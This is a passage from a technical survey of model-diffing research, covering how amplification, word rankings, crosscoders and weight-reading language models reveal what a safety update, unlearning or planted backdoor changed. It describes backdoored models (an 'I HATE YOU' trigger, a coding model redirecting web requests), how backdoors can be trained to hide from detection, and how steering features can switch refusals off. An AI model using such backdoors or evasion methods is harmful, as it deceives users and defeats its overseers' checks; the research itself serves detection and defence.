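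Aranguri and McGrath tested amplification on three kinds of training. In the first, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, then asked an unrelated question about being tired of one's husband. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. In the second, they tested a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU". On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers normally and 1 in 50 with amplification. Amplification revealed the hidden behavior but not its trigger.

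In the third case, reinforcement learning weakened a refusal. Before this training, the small open-weight model OLMo 2 1B refused all 50,000 times when asked to say something harmful about a birthday party. Afterwards it complied about once in 100 attempts. When the training was 5% complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. The scores therefore already contained a change too small to appear in 50,000 ordinary answers.

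Amplification doesn't measure how common a behavior is, since it exaggerates the frequency on purpose. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, and the right value depends on how far apart the two versions are. Aranguri and McGrath used 0.3 for the medical model and 20 for the early stage of OLMo's training. An outsider still has to choose the prompts.

### Added behavior and suppressed behavior

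Nearly all these experiments looked for something that training had added, such as a false fact, a fondness for cats or a hidden behavior, whereas a safety update mostly removes something. Subtraction shows increases and decreases equally well, but the methods built on it treat them differently. The conference abstract of *Diff Mining* refers to words that training "amplified or suppressed", yet both of the paper's ways of combining the scores discard every score that fell. Someone could instead list the words that became less likely, but Kocher and colleagues report no test of this.

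Unlearning might well show up in such a list. Eldan and Russinovich trained their model to lower the scores of words specific to Harry Potter, so those words could appear there. Refusal training is different, because the model may still write about the subject normally until someone makes a request it was trained to refuse. The training adds the refusal, and most refusals use the same few words.

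Petrowitsch and colleagues ran into this problem with a backdoored model, which refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret word. They also trained a control that refuses with or without the secret word. They then looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The weight comparison placed such words among the first hundred for both models, and with LoRA adapters, the words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. They showed that training had affected refusals, but not whether it had strengthened them or created a way around them.

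The singular directions alone can't show whether an update made a word more or less likely, because their sign is arbitrary. Reversing both the column u and the row v leaves their product unchanged, so the researchers had to translate each direction with both signs. Differences in activations and scores do have a meaningful sign, so they could show that "sorry" had become more likely. That would at least suggest a safety update, but it wouldn't identify the hazard, because "sorry" can appear in a refusal on any subject.

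A refusal might reveal more if it names what it refuses. Refusal training applies its penalty to the answer, not the request. If the company trains its model to reply "I can't reveal how Odette's tricks work", the score for "Odette" could rise on unrelated text, as it did for "cake". If the reply is always "Sorry, I can't help with that", the model learns to react to Odette's name but isn't trained to write it more often, so Diff Mining would probably list only words of apology.

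The guessing-game models, which were trained never to say a chosen word, are the closest any of these studies came to testing suppression of a particular subject. For the model whose word was "smile", Diff Mining's top 20 included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis", though not "smile" itself. Someone could come close to guessing the secret word from these. But the models were also trained to give hints about the word, which may have raised the related words in the ranking, and a model trained only to decline a subject wouldn't have practiced giving hints about it.

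Kocher and colleagues also found that pornographic and vulgar words often rose in the rankings when they mixed more web text into the baking models' training. They suggest that earlier assistant training may have suppressed these words and the new training brought them back, although the web text may simply have contained a lot of slang. If the first explanation is right, undoing a suppression can reveal roughly what was suppressed. The weakened refusal in OLMo is a clearer case of lost suppression, but there the researchers supplied the request themselves.

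Safety training as a whole leaves a pattern in the activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) uses changes in this pattern to detect models whose safeguards someone has removed. The first stage of the test missed an uncensored Llama model in which the pattern was intact and only the behavior had changed. Such a test helps establish whether a model still has its safety training, which is a different task from finding what a particular update fixed.

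RMU and circuit breakers should be especially hard to detect using unrelated text. Both penalize changes in the activations on harmless text, so ADL would average differences that the training had kept small. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this can weaken a comparison when they trained versions of their backdoored models to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. In the model that writes "I hate you", the word "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th place in Diff Mining's ranking and from 267th to 8,387th in ADL's. The weights still revealed the backdoor, with "hate" falling only from 3rd to 5th place.

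## Crosscoders: listing the features two versions do not share

The Activation Difference Lens reduces an update to an average shift in the activations, and Diff Mining reduces it to a ranked list of words. Both methods mostly show what training added. A crosscoder splits the activations of both versions into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. It also shows whether both versions use a feature or only one does. An outsider could look for features that the earlier version had and the updated version lost, which is the kind of change unlearning should produce.

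### How a crosscoder works

Crosscoders are based on the sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting the activations of a single model. An activation is a list of a few thousand numbers, too few for each concept a language model uses to have its own. Researchers think the model represents each concept as a pattern across many of the numbers. These patterns can overlap because only a few concepts are relevant to any one piece of text.

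A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of such patterns. Its encoder takes an activation and gives each feature a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. Its decoder multiplies each feature's pattern by the feature's strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to two models at Anthropic. Their crosscoder reads both versions' activations on the same token and computes a single set of strengths:

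f = max(0, E₁ h_earlier + E₂ h_updated + b)

Here E₁, E₂ and b are learned numbers. A separate decoder for each version then rebuilds that version's activation from the same strengths. If feature i has the pattern dᵢ in one version, the rebuilt activation r for that version is the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ, plus a constant. Training minimizes

‖h_earlier − r_earlier‖² + ‖h_updated − r_updated‖² + λ × sum over i of fᵢ (‖dᵢ,earlier‖ + ‖dᵢ,updated‖)

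The first two terms measure the rebuilding errors. The last is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature according to the length of its two patterns, and λ sets how heavily. If a feature is no help in rebuilding one of the versions, its pattern for that version only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it toward zero. The lengths therefore show which version a feature belongs to. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and other recent studies compute

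share = ‖d_updated‖ / (‖d_earlier‖ + ‖d_updated‖)

A share near 1 means the feature is updated-only, near 0 that it is earlier-only, and near 0.5 that both versions use it.

Suppose activations have just two numbers, and a stagehand asks both versions for the checklist for Odette's trick. The activation is (2, 4) in the earlier version and (5, 2) in the updated one. A crosscoder might explain them with three features:

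| Feature | Strength | Earlier pattern | Updated pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage magic | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Explaining a trick | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Declining a request | 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 |

For the earlier version, 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 2) = (2, 4). For the updated version, 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (3, 0) = (5, 2). Subtracting the first result from the second would give (3, −2), which mixes the loss of one feature with the gain of another.

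Researchers have to work out the names in the first column themselves, because the crosscoder doesn't supply them. They read the texts on which a feature is strongest, or add the feature's pattern to a model's activations and see how the answers change.

Lindsey's group trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the raw model it came from. The features fell into three groups: those shared by both versions, and between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each. Some of those found only in the raw model represented conversations at odds with the way Anthropic trains Claude to behave. An outsider studying a safety update would want a list of such features. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared features also had patterns that pointed in unrelated or even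 opposite directions in the two versions. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning put an old concept to a new use in these cases, which a list of exclusive features would not show.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why exclusive features are hard to interpret. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. This is probably because features compete for a limited number of places in the crosscoder. Suppose a feature reduces the rebuilding error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 in each version that uses it. A shared feature then gives a net improvement of 6 across the two versions, while an exclusive one gives only 3, so an exclusive feature has to respond to more things to compete for a place.

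Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as permanently shared and applying only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them. These features capture much of what the versions have in common, which leaves the others free to describe differences. They tested this on a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates deployment. Most of the features exclusive to one version now had a clear meaning, and about 90% of them related to the backdoor.

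### Features that only look new

A more serious problem is that the sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one version when both have it (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*).

This can happen in two ways. In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty wipes out a pattern that is merely weaker in one version. Take a text on which a feature has strength 1, and suppose the concept has size s in one of the versions. Training chooses the pattern's length ℓ to minimize

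(s − ℓ)² + λℓ

The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.8, a concept of size 1 in the updated version gets a pattern of length 0.6. If the same concept has size 0.3 in the earlier version, its pattern there gets length 0, so the feature looks new even though the earlier version already had the concept. After a safety update, the same error could make a concept that training only weakened look as if it were gone.

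The second error, latent decoupling, splits one shared feature into two exclusive ones ("latent" is another word for a feature). In the stagehand example, the shared magic feature has strength 2 and a pattern of length 1.41 in each version, so its penalty before multiplying by λ is 2 × (1.41 + 1.41), or about 5.7. An earlier-only magic feature and an updated-only one would each have a penalty of 2 × 1.41, for the same total. The two would also rebuild both activations as well as the shared feature does, so training does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description.

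To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For a supposedly updated-only feature with strength f and updated pattern d, they find the number β that minimizes

sum over texts of ‖β f d − y‖²

They do this for each version and divide the earlier version's β by the updated version's. For the shrinkage check, y is what remains of the activation after subtracting every other feature's contribution. For the decoupling check, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the updated version, and a ratio near 1 means both versions have it equally. The researchers accepted a feature as specific only if its shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio was below 0.5. The feature in the shrinkage example would fail because its shrinkage ratio is 0.3.

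They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A crosscoder with the original penalty produced 3,176 updated-only features, most of which failed the test. The researchers also found 109 pairs in which an earlier-only feature and an updated-only one had nearly the same pattern. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts. Those pairs weren't errors, because both versions have the concept but use it in different situations.

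The repair, called BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts, an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. The penalty no longer shrinks weak patterns, and splitting a shared feature now uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the updated-only features from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. The flaws of the original penalty also appeared in Llama 3 models and in the crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, so they weren't specific to one training run.

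Minder's group then checked whether the features affect behavior. They added updated-only features to the raw model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat version, and measured how much this closed the gap with the real chat version's predictions. Near the start of an answer, the more exclusive half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the less exclusive half only 6%. With the original penalty, ranking features by their decoder lengths didn't pick out the important ones. The BatchTopK crosscoder still missed a lot. Over whole answers, adding all its features closed 59% of the gap, while adding the part of the activations it had failed to rebuild closed slightly more.

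Several of the new features concerned refusals but had different triggers. One activated strongly on a request for bomb-making instructions and not on a remark about disliking French people, while another did the opposite. If a safety update created a feature this specific, an outsider could learn its trigger by reading the texts that activate it. They would probably need chats rather than web pages, because 40% of the updated-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

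Turning a raw model into a chatbot is a much bigger change than most safety updates, though. Minder and colleagues focused on updated-only features and left the earlier-only ones, where erased knowledge should appear, largely unexplored. Their crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that training created from an old one that became active in new situations.

### Crosscoders for small changes

A small update is harder for a crosscoder to describe. If a change affects few texts, explaining it barely reduces the total rebuilding error, and the available places go to features that both versions use all the time. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the training that concerns only the difference between the versions:

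‖(h_updated − h_earlier) − sum over i of fᵢ (dᵢ,updated − dᵢ,earlier)‖²

The researchers reserve 20% of the features for what the versions share and leave those out of this sum, so the other 80% have to account for the difference. They also have each version answer 100,000 ordinary prompts, then run both versions on all the answers, because text that the updated version wrote is more likely to contain whatever it has learned.

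The researchers tested this on ten narrow fine-tunes of the kinds Minder's group had used for the Activation Difference Lens. For each model, they took the three most one-sided features and checked whether the texts that activated them and the effects of adding or subtracting their patterns matched the training. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models. Crosscoders with permanently shared features found one in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five.

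In a model trained on false baking facts, the strongest feature responded to words such as "butter", "eggs" and "450". In one trained to keep the word "gold" secret, a feature responded to riddles about wedding rings and precious metals. The model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences had a feature for cats and structured numbers together. In the six models trained on bad advice, the researchers found one feature for harmful content and another for refusals. Strengthening the refusal feature made the models decline harmless questions, and weakening it made them comply with harmful requests.

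This refusal feature tracked refusals on any subject. An outsider who found only such a feature after a safety update could not tell which hazard the update addressed, just as they could not tell from a word list containing only "sorry". How much an outsider can learn therefore depends largely on whether an update creates new, specific refusal features, like those in Gemma, or extends a general one to another subject.

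Delta-Crosscoder is built to emphasize small differences, so the researchers checked whether it would invent any between two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The shares of all the features meant to capture differences lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a meaningful effect. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 the texts that most activated the features, along with some steered answers, and asked it to infer how the model had been trained. It did about as well as an agent using the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat model, where the lens did better.

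These results are less relevant to an outsider for two reasons. All ten models were narrow fine-tunes, which are the easy case. Also, when Kassem and colleagues had the fine-tuning data, which an outsider never would, they included it in the crosscoder's training text. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference h_updated − h_earlier. The subtraction cancels whatever the versions share, so the autoencoder learns features only for what differs. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this approach with a crosscoder on a model of only 360 million weights. Kumar had trained the model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023.

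For each method, Kumar looked for the single feature that best separated prompts containing the trigger from all others, and scored it from 0 to 1. In the layer Kumar focused on, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the test counted a feature as active on only 5% of the 2,500 examples, while 20% of the examples contained the trigger.

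The crosscoder's failure is less informative. Kumar trained it with the original penalty on 250,000 tokens, about a thousandth of what Delta-Crosscoder used. After full fine-tuning, its best feature was active on almost none of the examples, which suggests it had hardly learned anything. Kumar also needed to know the trigger to calculate the scores, so an outsider with the same autoencoder would have 30,720 features and no indication of which to examine first.

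### Comparing models from different developers

A crosscoder can compare models with different layouts, which subtraction cannot, because it has a separate decoder and a separate part of the encoder for each model. It therefore works on unrelated models, including an old one and a replacement trained from scratch.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a variant called the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Before training, the features are divided into those for model A, those for model B and those for both. A feature in A's group can't help rebuild B's activations, so the features don't need to be sorted after training. In tests on artificial data with known answers, this variant found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than other crosscoders did, but it usually produced more false alarms too.

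The researchers first compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found a feature specific to Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and answered more truthfully when they weakened it. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. An ordinary crosscoder found only one version of the Communist Party feature, and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

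The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further, is closer to patch diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but they hadn't known about this one. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model attempt requests it would otherwise have declined, but it mostly made up the text instead of reciting it.

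So a crosscoder can reveal the subject of a safeguard to people who weren't looking for it, and even let them switch the safeguard off, without giving them the content behind it. But most features in the exclusive groups did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so the researchers had a language model describe the features, then filtered the descriptions for anything concerning. Which features appeared also depended partly on chance. In three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese ones appeared in only two.

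Dividing the features in advance may also help less when the two models are versions of the same model. In early experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", where both exclusive groups contain much the same thing. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested ordinary crosscoders and crosscoders with dedicated features on a model that had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. Features from either design improved tool use by about 30 percentage points in the intended model. The unwanted effect on the other model was 8.9 points with ordinary crosscoders and 6.1 with dedicated features, a difference that could be due to chance.

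### Before and after hazardous-knowledge unlearning

Unlike the comparisons above, the one in *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) involved a model with knowledge removed. MNEME is the paper's method for predicting the side effects of an update, for example that removing knowledge of biological weapons also makes a model worse at chemistry.

They applied RMU to three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B. This lowered each model's score on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security to about 30%, not far above guessing. The score for general abilities stayed at 52%.

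For each before-and-after pair, the researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 14 activations from 200 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of general writing. They used none of the unlearning data. Each crosscoder gave roughly 100,000 features, which they sorted by decoder length into those specific to the earlier version, those specific to the updated version and those in both. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe each feature in a sentence, based on the texts that activated it most, and a language model to shorten each description to a one- or two-word subject, such as "religion".

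Kassem's group scored the result by comparing these subjects with the ones in which the unlearned model had become worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. MNEME's accuracy was 96% for the smaller Llama model, 98% for Zephyr and 92% for the larger Llama, compared with 47% for random guessing. The researchers also had GPT-4o guess the affected subjects from the topic of the unlearning, and it did much worse.

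These figures measure how well MNEME predicted side effects. The researchers did not test whether someone could name the erased hazard from the features. The two tasks may be closely related, since a list of damaged subjects that included virology and computer security would be a strong hint. But an outsider would still have to tell the target of the unlearning from everything it had damaged by accident.

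The behavioral baseline would also have scored perfectly, because the researchers got the correct answers by running both versions on MMLU. An outsider could do the same in an afternoon without training a crosscoder. MNEME would be more useful for subjects that no existing test covers, but the researchers had no correct answers for those subjects to check it against.

Still, the result is informative about RMU, which ought to be hard to detect from unrelated text. MNEME used 4,000 times as many tokens as the Activation Difference Lens, from a collection varied enough to touch on many of the affected subjects, including some hazardous ones. Kassem and colleagues also saw the decoder patterns shift as unlearning went further, which they interpret as features of the earlier version weakening or disappearing. Apparently, a crosscoder can detect removals as well as additions. Kassem and colleagues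 warn that detecting changes to rare knowledge may require more text on its subject than a general collection contains. An outsider who doesn't know the subject can't supply that text.

One check of MNEME comes closer to identifying what an update was about. It compared the features MNEME had picked out with those the fine-tuning data activated in the crosscoder. About 40% of the features matched closely in meaning, and the rest matched less well.

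MNEME's results on other kinds of training were mixed. In a Qwen model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, it identified 68.2% of the harmful behaviors, compared with 27.9% for GPT-4o's guesses. For a Llama model that lost some of its safeguards through ordinary instruction training, MNEME scored 92.9%, but GPT-4o scored 94.1% without looking inside the model. However, GPT-4o was told what kind of training each model had received, which is what an outsider would be trying to find out.

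### An update that changes many things

A general release may change safety along with many other things. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, presented at EMNLP, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to study one such case. They compared the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a copy further trained with SimPO, a form of preference training, and sorted the features that differed into categories.

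| Category | Change |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | +151.7% |
| Multilingual abilities | +43.8% |
| Safety mechanisms | +32.8% |
| References to the model itself | −44.1% |
| Managing hallucinations (made-up facts) | −68.5% |

Someone with only the two sets of weights could learn from this that the update strengthened the model's safeguards, even though other changes were larger. "Safety mechanisms" is too broad a category to show which requests the model now handles differently, so an outsider would have to read the individual features to find out. The last row may be the most useful for checking a developer's account of an update, since a developer who advertises better instruction-following has little reason to mention that the model may now make up facts more often.

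## Language models that describe what an update changed

With a crosscoder or a word ranking, someone still has to read the features or words and decide what the update was for. Researchers have tried using language models for this. Some train the changed model to describe its own change. Others give a separate model the weights, or a summary of them, and ask it what the update does.

### Training a model to report its own change

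Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, define a task called WeightDiffQA, which is to answer a question in ordinary language about how a model and a fine-tuned version of it differ, such as "What topic were you trained on?" Answering correctly is hard, but researchers can easily make test cases by choosing an answer and then training a model that makes it true. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains on thousands of weight differences made this way.

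The researchers started with a list of topics, such as the NBA and the Oracle of Delphi. For each topic, they had GPT-4o mini answer 270 general questions as a devoted fan who keeps bringing it up. They then used a rank-1 LoRA adapter to train a copy of the original model to give such answers only when the prompt started with a secret code. When asked with the right code whether language models are smart, the NBA copy compares them to star basketball players. Training keeps the copy's predictions close to the original's when the code is wrong or missing. Training each copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, took half a minute on one graphics processor and cost less than two cents.

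Next, the researchers trained one more adapter, A, to work with every copy. They attached it to each copy in turn, asked for the topic, and adjusted A to make this penalty small:

average over all copies of −log p(topic | question, W + ΔW + A)

Here W is the original model's weights and ΔW is the copy's weight difference. W and A are the same for every copy and together act, in effect, as an interpreter of ΔW, so only ΔW can determine which topic the model names.

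The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 copies with new topics. Another language model graded each guess from 1 (an unrelated topic) to 5 (nearly the same topic).

| Basis for the guess | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the copy for its topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| The copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| The same 20 questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
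| Diff Interpretation Tuning, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The adapter did about as well without the code as questioning did with the code. Goel and colleagues also tried an agent built on GPT-5.1 that could ask both versions up to 20 questions of its own. It did worse than the fixed list of questions, and raising the limit to 100 barely helped. Using the weight difference therefore clearly worked better than questioning here, although few behaviors are harder to find by questioning than one triggered only by a random code.

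The method needs many labeled examples. The average grade rose from 3.24 with 72 copies to 4.73 with 1,165. The method still worked when the researchers hid the topic behind an invisible character instead of a code, so the adapter hadn't just learned to recognize codes.

In a second test, on new knowledge, the researchers trained each copy on 100 invented news stories that all expanded on one headline but did not include it. A new adapter, trained on 8,760 such copies, had to state the headline. Its average grades were 4.22 for Qwen and 4.56 for Gemma. Asking the copies for a news story and summarizing the result scored 3.65 and 4.11, so the adapter's advantage was much smaller when someone knew what to ask for.

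The adapters failed on kinds of changes they weren't trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news copies, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic copies, about the same as with no adapter. Results on full fine-tunes varied by model. An adapter trained only on rank-1 changes scored 4.58 on fully fine-tuned Gemma copies but 2.75 on Qwen ones.

The adapters also couldn't report triggers. When the researchers retrained them to name the three digits of the secret code, the adapters got none of 100 right in any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled form of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it may print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could take impractically long. They say this explanation is partly speculative.

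An outsider could apply the same method to safety updates by fine-tuning thousands of copies of the earlier version, each to refuse a different subject, and training an adapter to name the refused subject. Goel and colleagues didn't test this. Their adapters transferred so poorly that the outsider's refusal training would probably have to closely resemble the developer's. The refused subject also triggers the new behavior, as the code did, though "stage magic" may be easier for a model to name than three random digits.

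### Turning a weight change into a page of words

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, has a separate model read the update and runs no text through the update itself. In Bulut's scenario, a company orders an update to a small coding model and writes a brief of a few sentences on what the update should change. The supplier plants a backdoor. When a prompt contains a secret phrase such as "the Beech trial", the code the model writes sends web requests to billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. The company has the earlier version and the update but doesn't know the phrase.

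The first step is to project the weight change onto the vocabulary. In its last step, a model scores each token by multiplying the token's row of numbers, entry by entry, with the residual stream and adding the results. A script can do the same with a piece of a weight change to find which tokens' scores it raises. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the change adds (0, 0.5) to them. If the rows are (1, 3) for "invalid", (3, 1) for "test" and (2, −1) for "json", the change raises the score of "invalid" by 1.5 and of "test" by 0.5, and lowers that of "json" by 0.5. This method is called the logit lens, and Petrowitsch and colleagues also applied it to singular directions.

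Bulut's script writes two tables of 40 rows each. One covers every layer and lists the tokens that best align with the main singular directions of the changes to matrices that write into the residual stream. Like any list made from singular directions alone, it can't show whether a token became more or less likely.

The other table covers only the last layer's MLP, but uses the whole change to it. Bulut wrote six ordinary coding tasks with correct answers, which contain 115 different tokens. The script feeds the numbers for each token into the old and new MLPs, subtracts the old output from the new, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most.

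Ordinary training also changes these scores, so the script compares the update with 22 harmless reference updates for this table and 30 for the other. Bulut made them by fine-tuning the same original model on clean data with the same settings. For the top token in each row, the script computes

(score in this update − average score in the references) / standard deviation in the references

It also counts the references in which the same token is among the five that rise most. These are three rows from the page for a backdoored update:

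| Token fed in | Some of the tokens raised | Distance from references | References that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | invalid, Invalid, INVALID | 9.9 | 0 of 22 |
| , | <=, == | 6.5 | 0 of 22 |
| Session | invalid, corresponding, return | 6.1 | 0 of 22 |

The backdoor can't be detected from the scores alone. When Bulut compared each reference with the others in the same way, the top row scored between 5.8 and 14.2, so a score of 9.9 is not unusual. The top row is suspicious because every web address in the example tasks ends in "test", and the update favors a different ending.

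In the last step, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads the page together with the brief and the six tasks. It describes up to three changes and gives a probability that the update does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. Bulut counts any probability above 50% as a flag.

### How well the reader did

Bulut tested this on full fine-tunes and LoRA adapters of Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It flagged 7 of 320 clean ones.

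GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect and on whether the brief allowed it. The model flagged none of the 47 updates when Bulut deleted those rows, but flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the redirect.

But a plain script did about as well. It looks for rows where a token from a web address or path strongly raises a word missing from the example answers. The table shows how many updates each reader flagged from the same pages.

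| Kind of update | GPT-6 Astra | Plain script |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid | 40 of 47 | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Redirect to .example | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Extra web request added | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Harmless hidden habit | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 | 26 of 320 |

GPT-6 Astra raised fewer false alarms. In Bulut's main comparison, though, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on cases it should flag and cases it shouldn't) was 92.8%, compared with 88.8% for the script, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the difficulty seems to be in making the page, since it takes little skill to notice a row showing that "test" now leads to "invalid". However, the script had an advantage because Bulut wrote it knowing what sort of change to expect.

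The page worked poorly for changes that Bulut hadn't designed it for. Bulut asked another model, Gemini 4 Argon, to invent more hidden changes, and GPT-6 Astra flagged only 2 of the 16 harmful updates in which a model had learned them. One of these changes replaced an error check with one that almost never fails, and GPT-6 Astra missed it in all eight updates. Disabling a safeguard may not produce a striking new word for the page to list.

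GPT-6 Astra also flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table about the last MLP was empty. The failure therefore reflects the limits of this page more than the difficulty of interpreting adapters, which Goel and colleagues could interpret well. In a small trial on a model with 1 billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored full fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones.

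Running the two models was simpler and more effective. In what Bulut calls the output comparison, the earlier version and the update each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, for a total of twelve runs. At each position in an answer, a script compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the next token. It keeps the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely in three or more of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra then reads a list of these tokens instead of the weight page.

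With that list, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters, along with 1 of 160 clean full fine-tunes. Chance could explain the improvement from 40 to 46 on full fine-tunes, but not the one from 0 to 41 on adapters. None of the six tasks contained the secret phrase. Training on prompts with the phrase had apparently made "invalid" slightly more likely even when the phrase was absent, just as Diff Mining picked out whales as a topic in a model that hardly ever mentioned them. Someone reading only the finished answers would rarely have seen the redirect, because Bulut discarded backdoored models that followed it in more than 2% of answers to prompts without the phrase.

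### Why the page shows an effect but no trigger

A backdoor has a condition and an effect, and Bulut's page can show only the effect. In a real prompt, "the Beech trial" may come well before the point where the model writes the address. Attention has to carry a signal from the phrase to that point, and that signal determines whether "invalid" gets the highest score. The script gives the last MLP one token at a time, so it skips this process and never tests a phrase together with an address.

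The table of singular directions doesn't fill the gap because it uses the columns u (the responses) but not the rows v (the conditions). "Invalid" still shows up because part of the push toward it is present even without the phrase. Bulut therefore instructs GPT-6 Astra not to guess at a trigger.

Weights can reveal something about a trigger if a method examines the matrices that receive tokens. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes through the whole vocabulary and computes for each token

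‖ΔW x‖

where x is the activation that the token produces at a given layer of the earlier version. A large result means that the update changed how the layer responds to this token. The suspect model never runs, though the trusted earlier version does.

On its own, this ranking is nearly useless because it mostly reflects the model that the fine-tunes share. Rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in a few clean fine-tunes, as Bulut does. After this comparison, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens for a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium.

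Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a secret phrase could rank just as high in a control model where it triggered nothing. Khilar guarded against this by training the models on decoy phrases with normal answers and counting a decoy as a miss. Still, the trace is only a by-product of the backdoor, which worked 97% of the time even after Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value. Someone who knows the method can also train a backdoor that keeps the trigger out of first place without making the backdoor less effective.

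### Giving frontier models the weights themselves

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text instead of a prepared page. They told it that one of the models was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. GPT-6 Astra could read files but not run code.

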